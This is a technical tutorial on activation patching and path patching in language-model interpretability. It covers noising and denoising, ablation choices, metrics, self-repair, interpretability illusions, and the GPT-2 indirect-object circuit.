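A head that recovers 50% isn't necessarily responsible for half of the behaviour, since three heads that pass on the same information could each recover 60%. A patch can also increase recovery by damaging the model's computation. If it left the model with no preference between the names, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 25%, even though the patch had restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

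Patching effects expressed as percentages become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the runs have logit differences of 1.00 and 0.98, a stray change of 0.1 would count as 500% of the gap. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in one of its controls by reporting absolute logit differences.

A score near 100% can also be trivial. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched late layers of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, on two formal tasks. Patching the final layer at the position that gives the answer recovered exactly 100%. This was guaranteed, because only a rescaling step and the output layer come afterwards, so the paper used the result to check its procedure. One layer earlier, recovery was already 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on the other. A late state may already contain the finished answer, so high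 recovery there reveals little about how the model found it.

### Noising, denoising and redundant components

The procedure above is called denoising, and it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component is used.

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. In an AND arrangement the model needs both, and in an OR arrangement either is enough.

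| A | B | Behaviour under AND | Behaviour under OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Present | Present |
| Clean | Corrupted | Absent | Present |
| Corrupted | Clean | Absent | Present |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Absent | Absent |

Noising starts from the top row and corrupts one component. Under OR, the behaviour remains because the other component is enough to produce it. A researcher who noised A and B separately would see no effect either time and might conclude that neither matters. Denoising starts from the bottom row, and restoring either component brings the behaviour back.

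Under AND, noising either component removes the behaviour, so both show up. Denoising one of them achieves nothing while the other is still corrupted.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Both results depend on the rest of the run, since noising tests necessity while everything else is clean, and denoising tests sufficiency given whatever the corrupted prompt still provides. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels its noising and denoising modes with the same terms.

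An activation can be sufficient and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Noising either component breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output, but denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

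Noising components in combination is one way to deal with redundancy, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and many more groups of three or more. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both noising and denoising instead. It adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions of A and B sum, and proves that noising recovers complete AND and additive arrangements while denoising recovers complete OR and additive ones. A connection that appears only under noising therefore belongs to an AND, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR, and one that appears under both is additive. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps weaker connections than the other, some additive connections will appear in only one search and be misclassified.

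In their experiments, OR arrangements typically linked backup routes for the same function, and AND arrangements often joined different functions that the task required. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss some of the backups. Some heads take over only after another head has failed, which a fixed OR arrangement does not capture.

### What to put in the component's place

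| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The component's entire output | Later layers may never have encountered a zero there |
| The average over many prompts | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | The average may not resemble any real activation |
| The value from a run with noisy input | Information about the words that received noise | The noise is unlike anything in training |
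| The value from another prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | It misses everything that the prompts share |

Suppose one number in a head's output is close to 10 on every prompt. It carries no information about the prompt, but later layers were trained with it near 10, so setting it to zero could disrupt the model badly. Replacing it with its average would barely change it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the parts needed for one task and found that preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. Any remaining harm is then better evidence that the model needed the information in that output, and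 not just a reasonable value there.

Taking replacement activations from another prompt gives the researcher the most control. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking activations from "The Louvre is in" to trace the landmark, or from the Italian version of the sentence to trace the language. Mueller and colleagues describe this method as high in precision and low in recall. It finds components that respond to the chosen contrast but misses others the task requires.

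The choice of contrast strongly affected the results on the Mary and John task. Zhang and Nanda looked for two groups of heads from the known circuit: three "name movers", which copy a name to the output, and four heads that steer the name movers away from "John". When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected one name mover and three of the steering heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers and none of the steering heads. Either experiment alone would have been misleading about which heads the model uses.

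They also compared swapping words with adding noise. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, as in the work of Meng and colleagues. This peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by swaps such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with several kinds of noise, but comparing kinds of noise could not reveal a problem common to all of them. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper peak.

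Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts about Mary and John, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the names reversed. After noise, attention was divided between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the steering heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They call the evidence tentative, but it fits the idea that noise does more than remove the name.

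In other cases the choice matters less. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* compares noise with neutral replacement words. The results agreed in late layers but not in early ones, and the paper's main conclusions held under both methods.

Copying part of an activation from one prompt into another can produce an unnatural state, even when both prompts are real. Suppose a model's natural states are pairs of numbers no further than 1 from the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first number from one into the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching will eventually produce such states in a simple setting of this kind, and finds that three popular techniques shift activations away from their natural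 distribution in practice. Some of these shifts may be harmless, but a changed output could be a response to the unnatural state.

### How to measure the change

A patch that adds 2 to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4. If the token started at 1%, its probability rises to 7%, and if it started at 30%, it rises to 76%. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases, but the change in probability depends on the starting point.

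Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. The Mary and John circuit contains two such heads. After the word swap, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads fell below Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold when they measured probability, but both passed when they measured logit difference.

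The metric also affected the claim that facts are recalled at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of MLP patches at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A figure above 1 means the last token matters more than the middle tokens. For the same model and facts, the last token's importance ranges from overwhelming to less than that of the middle tokens.

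A third option, KL divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the clean run, q is its probability in the patched run, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the two runs give identical probabilities. KL divergence doesn't require the researcher to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

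Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts with word swaps and scoring patches by logit difference where possible, and patching single layers before windows of layers. Recent work often takes a similar approach. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and corrupts either the word or the letter. It doesn't use probabilities to score patches because they were noisy where the model had already suppressed the correct answer.

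### Ablation and steering

Ablation with zeros or averages is also an intervention, but it doesn't isolate a contrast. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect the landmark, the language and the kind of sentence, and ablating a component can affect the answer if the model relies on it for any of these. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might make the verb "is" less likely after "The dog", but this would reveal little about how the model handles grammatical agreement in general.

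An ablation that changes nothing is also weak evidence that a component is unused, because, as with noising, redundant components can hide its effect. Deleting one direction can likewise leave a property readable from others, as in amnesic probing, and *Refit the Probe* rejects such a deletion as a test of necessity.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction:

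h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on matched examples that don't. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on truthfulness in which this difference steered models better than the direction learned by a probe.

A probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the property changes. For example, if an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the property and n is unrelated variation, the best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing s alone moves the activation along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which does not depend on s.

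Successful steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it, because the added vector may push activations to values they never reach on ordinary prompts. For example, a vector could make a model refuse every request even if its ordinary refusals depended on something else. Showing normal use would require evidence that activations along the direction vary across natural prompts and that swapping those values between prompts changes the behaviour, although patching a single direction can also mislead.

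Steering often fails as well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes work by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and some moved the wrong way. Spurious biases also accounted for a substantial part of the apparent success on individual inputs.

### Stating the result in full

Because an intervention supports a claim only about the prompts tested, as Joshi and colleagues argue, a complete claim has the form: this replacement, at this site, on these prompts, changed this metric by this much. For causal tracing, it would read:

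One experiment on GPT-2 XL added noise to the subject of each prompt, then restored the clean layer 15 state at the subject's last token. Restoring that state raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly without the noise.

"Layer 15 recalls the fact" leaves out every condition on which the number depends and turns an average into a rule. When Meng and colleagues traced a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive state was at "Mitsubishi", and the state at "Electric" had little effect. Even the full sentence doesn't specify what information the restored state contains or which later components read it.

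## How activation patching can mislead

A researcher can state every condition of a patching experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Other components may respond to the replacement in ways that hide what the patched component normally does. Patching one component can also change a behaviour that the model normally produces somewhere else.

### Other components make up for the loss

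Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function, so the small drop doesn't show that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the knockout. Before the knockout, only four of them had behaved much like name movers. Two others had copied both names equally, and one had mainly copied "John".

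Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had made GPT-2 able to compensate for missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues measured each attention layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers ablate the layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention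 layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often push the top answer's score down, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

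Possibly 30% of this repair involves no other head or neuron. The model's final rescaling step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream longer, so removing the head reduces the divisor and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

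Some models may show another kind of false repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens on ordinary text, without any ablation, and the correction grows with the previous layer's contribution. If a layer adds 1.0 to a score and the next layer subtracts 0.2, removing the first layer would also remove the correction, so the score would fall by only 0.8. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it doesn't explain the backup name movers.

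Heimersheim and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete. If backups restore 70% of a head's contribution, the missing 30% is often still large enough to detect. That is a reasonable general expectation, but a search that ignored effects below 10% would have missed the name movers. Comparing direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did, can help identify self-repair, which is a likely explanation when a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect. Removing the name movers barely changes the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that they play little part in producing it.

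### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing suggested that the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL retrieve facts about a subject. Meng and colleagues used this result to choose where to apply ROME, their method for changing a single fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had identified the right layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results go together for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and traced each one through the layers. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

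rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits to a fact did not generally work better at layers where that fact had a larger tracing effect, so tracing did not show where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

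ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits worked at the last layer. But the high scores are still a problem for tracing, because edits succeeded even at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods.

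They also tried tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across all tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of extra variation. It explained the most when the task was to force the correct answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject, which is the kind of prompt tracing itself uses.

The residual stream offers a simple explanation. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of contributions from three layers, 3 + 0 + 0, so that only the first layer supplies the fact. An editor who wants a score of 10 can add 7 at any of the three layers. Success at the third layer would show that it can affect the score, but not that it contributed anything before the edit. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because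 later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it.

These results are compatible with using causal tracing to find which activations carry information about a fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token. But their results count against using a trace to choose which layer to edit. They also undermine a common form of validation, in which researchers locate a behaviour, edit that location, and treat the edit's success as proof that they found the right place. Researchers would at least need to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

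### Patching a direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that could explain why edits succeed in unexpected places. It concerns a finer kind of patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ is the activation from the other prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, then

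patched h = h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

Patching individual directions in a model's activations lets a researcher look for the one that carries a particular property, such as which name comes first. But a direction can appear to carry the property even if the model never uses that direction.

Take a component whose activation is two numbers. The first is 1 when Mary comes first and −1 when John does, but nothing later in the model reads it. Later layers do read the second number and multiply it by 2, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The component therefore never affects the output. Now patch from a Mary-first prompt, with activation (1, 0), into a John-first prompt, with activation (−1, 0):

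| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 2 |

Along the diagonal, the two activations differ by about 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the original activation. The prompts really do differ in the number that nothing reads, and the patch writes part of that difference into the number that later layers read. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The output changes just as it would if the component carried the order of the names.

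Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, counting layers from zero. This MLP sits between the circuit's four steering heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. A matrix maps its 3,072 hidden activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after that layer, each to make the model answer as if the names were in the other order.

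| What they patched | Logit difference removed, MLP | Logit difference removed, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

A value above 100% means that patching made the model score the wrong name higher on average. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the model really uses the direction. Every direction there affects something later, so "disconnected" means only that the name movers' queries don't read it. In the MLP, patching the trained direction had a large effect, but patching everything at once slightly strengthened the right answer. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect when the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. This control is especially persuasive because a random MLP cannot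 have learned to represent the order of names.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction of an MLP's activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

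### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". An activation may well vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and they don't consider a patch that uses this variation deceptive. They think it reveals something about how the network represents information.

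They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Measuring a patch by the percentage of the logit difference it removes can be misleading here, because a patch that moves the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this argument. Several components usually carry the same signal, so a patch to one of them that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Both points are fair, and a researcher who looked only at how often the answer changed would probably have rejected the MLP direction.

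Another objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. Wu and colleagues use a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But removing the disconnected part of the third number's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8, so the direction would count as illusory under the test.

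That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would strengthen their objection, but at length 1 the patch gives the full output of 5, so the direction passes the test. The misleading direction, an equal mix of the first two numbers, also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output depends on only one direction in this network, so removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that direction. We therefore can't use this network to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network because rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, however, the test did separate the MLP direction from the residual-stream one.

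Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer, so it should be tested on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

Neither group thinks that the MLP normally gives the name movers information about which name came first. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, their direction succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream after the same layer and 4% of the time in the MLP. The two groups disagree about how to describe a direction that can change the output but usually doesn't. On either account, a researcher would be wrong to conclude that GPT-2 uses that direction on ordinary prompts just because patching it alone halved the logit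 difference.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose that patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. An explanation of a whole circuit may reuse that number to describe what happens after an earlier head, A, has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one head at a time may not reveal whether B's effect is still 0.5 after that change.

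In a toy example, A outputs a number a, which is 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies it, so b = a. Consider two rules for the model's output:

Rule 1: y = a + b

Rule 2: y = a + b + a(b − a)

| Experiment | a | b | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
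| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever A has its clean value or B copies A. Patching one head at a time always keeps one of these conditions true, so no number of such experiments can distinguish the two rules. Setting B to 2 adds 2 under both rules when A is clean, but when A has changed, it adds 2 under rule 1 and 4 under rule 2.

Connections in trained models are less exact than this, so single patches do give some information about such interactions. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. In each run, they derived an interaction like the extra term in rule 2 from the connection between the layers. They then calculated its mean squared size over the states reached by single patching and by joint patching, which changes both layers at once. It was more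 than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 of the 185 runs. Randomly chosen interactions can also come close to a ratio of ten, but in 180 runs the derived interaction had a higher ratio than 95% of the random ones.

These figures describe how easily an experiment could detect the interaction if it existed, but do not show that the models contain it. Kadu and colleagues also planned this analysis after collecting and inspecting the data.

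They tested for a real interaction in the Mary and John circuit, with a steering head as A and a name mover as B. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for each head's clean output. The test compares B's effect after A has changed with B's effect while A is clean:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

In the toy example, with u = 1 and v = 2, T is 0 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. In GPT-2 small, the typical size of T in the median run was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, and the largest deviation for any single state in that run was 17.4%. For these heads, an effect measured by patching one head was usually a good guide to its effect after the other had changed.

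Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts with criteria fixed in advance, and T was small enough in all eight sentence templates. The plan also required a comparison with control heads, but most of the controls' values were too close to numerical noise to judge. Because the test fixes the name mover's output, it excludes the main way steering heads are thought to work, which is by changing where the name movers attend and therefore what they write. The test shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively once both are set.

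### Activations that the model never produces

Patching can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would cause. In the two-number example, the patch produced (0, 1), although the second number is always 0 on real prompts. When Makelov and colleagues patched the MLP direction in GPT-2, they also pushed the MLP's output outside its usual range along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. In self-repair, backup heads may likewise be reacting to a damaged state that would never otherwise occur.

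The risk of a misleading result depends partly on what replaces the original activation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that activations from another prompt tend to keep the model closer to normal than zeros or averages do. Rushing and Nanda found an extreme case in the last attention layer of a small model. Replacing a head's output with zeros could raise the correct token's score, even though the head had been adding to that score. No later head or MLP could respond, so the increase came entirely from the final rescaling step.

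Makelov and colleagues recommend testing a patch along a direction by removing the direction's disconnected part and checking whether the effect persists. They also compare how much the disconnected and remaining parts vary across ordinary prompts. If most of the variation lies in the disconnected part, the patch may be working through a dormant direction.

Kadu and colleagues recommend recording the internal states that each patch reaches, as well as the outputs, and matching the range of patches before comparing two designs. In their own data, the single-site patches pushed activations up to 50% further than the replacement values, while the joint patches stopped at those values. As a result, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain an interaction that joint patching revealed less well than single-site patching, but only nine did once the ranges were matched.

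The recorded states make it possible to test whether a patched state is natural, which this checklist does not do. A researcher could run many ordinary prompts and see whether any brings the model close to the patched state. If none does, the experiment still shows how the model responds to that state, but it is weak evidence about how the model works normally. The comparison has to cover combinations of values as well as single values, because in the toy example with heads A and B, a = 1 and b = 0 can each occur on ordinary prompts but never together.

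## Path patching and the connections between components, 2022 onwards

Activation patching measures a component's combined effect along all paths, because every later layer receives what the component adds to the residual stream. In path patching, the researcher changes the signal only along chosen connections and keeps the original signal on all others. The result can support a claim that one head affects the answer by changing where another head attends.

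### Splitting an effect by route

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers:

A = f₀(x) + x

output = f₁(A) + A

Each layer adds its result to its own input, as in a transformer. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it. When x is 1, A is 2 + 1 = 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. When x is 2, A is 6 and the output is 24.

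If x stays at 1 but a researcher replaces the output of f₀ with its value for x = 2, which is 4 instead of 2, A rises to 5 and the final output rises to 15 + 5 = 20. Activation patching gives only the total increase of 8. Of this, 2 comes from the direct path from f₀ to the final output, and 6 comes from the path through f₁. The researcher can measure these amounts separately by sending the patched value along one path and the original value along the other.

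There are four routes from the input to the output. Giving each route its own copy of x turns the network into

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting one copy to 2 and leaving the rest at 1 gives the effect of that route alone. This is a path-specific effect, a concept Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take from Pearl. The table shows all four effects, first with the f₁ that triples its input and then with one that squares it.

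| Route that receives x = 2 | Increase if f₁ triples | Increase if f₁ squares |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 1 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 | 2 |
| Through f₁ only | 3 | 7 |
| Through f₀ and then f₁ | 6 | 16 |
| Sum of the four | 12 | 26 |
| All four routes at once | 12 | 30 |

With squaring, the separate effects add up to 4 less than the total, because part of the increase occurs only when both changes reach f₁ together. The route through f₀ and f₁ adds 16 if the other input to f₁ has its old value, but 20 if that input has changed. A transformer's layers are also nonlinear, so the size of a path's effect depends on what the other paths carry.

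### Path patching in GPT-2

At each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion routes through the model's 12 layers, even without counting token positions. Wang and colleagues therefore tested connections between pairs of components. To measure how a head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver), they ran the model four times.

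1. Run the original prompt about Mary and John and store the activations.
2. Run a prompt with three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John", and store those activations too.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second run and all other heads frozen at their original values. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record the input that the receiver would get.
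4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through them, but not routes that pass only through MLP layers. A "direct" effect in this work therefore means one that reaches the receiver without passing through another head. In the last run, the receiver's changed output can spread through the rest of the model, so the measured effect includes both the connection from sender to receiver and every route that continues from it.

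The receiver can also be a single input of a head, either its queries, its keys or its values. The values determine what the head copies. Patching only the queries tests whether a sender affects where the receiver attends from a given position.

### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues began at the output and looked for the heads that affect it directly. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching the connection from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching the connections from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (Layers and heads count from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.)

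These results identified the heads but not their function. On average, the three helpful heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59. To check whether these heads would copy any name they attended to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head copies, and applied the output layer. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. The two harmful heads lowered the score of whichever name they attended to, possibly because this reduces the loss from confident mistakes.

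Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The keys at "Mary" were an unlikely source, because the name comes early in the sentence, before the model can tell which name will be repeated. They therefore patched connections into the name movers' queries at the final word, and found that four heads had the largest effects. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". These are the steering heads mentioned earlier, which they call S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, "John". This experiment supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name movers, which ablating the four heads could not have established.

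The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next patched connections into these heads' values at that token. They found four heads. Two attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the other two attend to the word just after the first "John", which is typical of induction heads. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token last time. Wang and colleagues then patched paths into the keys of these induction heads and found two heads in earlier layers that attend to the previous token.

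Further searches brought the total to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal, using the mark left by the previous-token heads |
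| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is weaker for some rows than for others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also left the MLP layers unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how heads pass information to one another, with an unknown amount of processing in between.

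### What the S-inhibition heads send

The S-inhibition heads might reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John", or to the position where "John" first occurred. On an ordinary prompt, both signals lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching the four heads' outputs from altered prompts into the original run. They used activation patching because the later heads also influence one another, and freezing them would have hidden that influence. The prompts below illustrate the six conditions.

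| Prompt that supplies the four heads' outputs | Name to avoid | Position to avoid | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John ... John gave" | John | Second | 3.55 |
| "Anna and Tom ... Tom gave" | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| "John and Mary ... Mary gave" | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| "John and Mary ... John gave" | John | First | −0.99 |
| "Tom and Anna ... Tom gave" | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
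| "Mary and John ... Mary gave" | Mary | First | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. In the fourth row, the patched outputs still carry the signal to avoid "John", yet the model prefers "John" because the position signal now directs attention away from "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the six results fit a simple sum fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · n

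Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. The formula is off by less than 0.3 on average.

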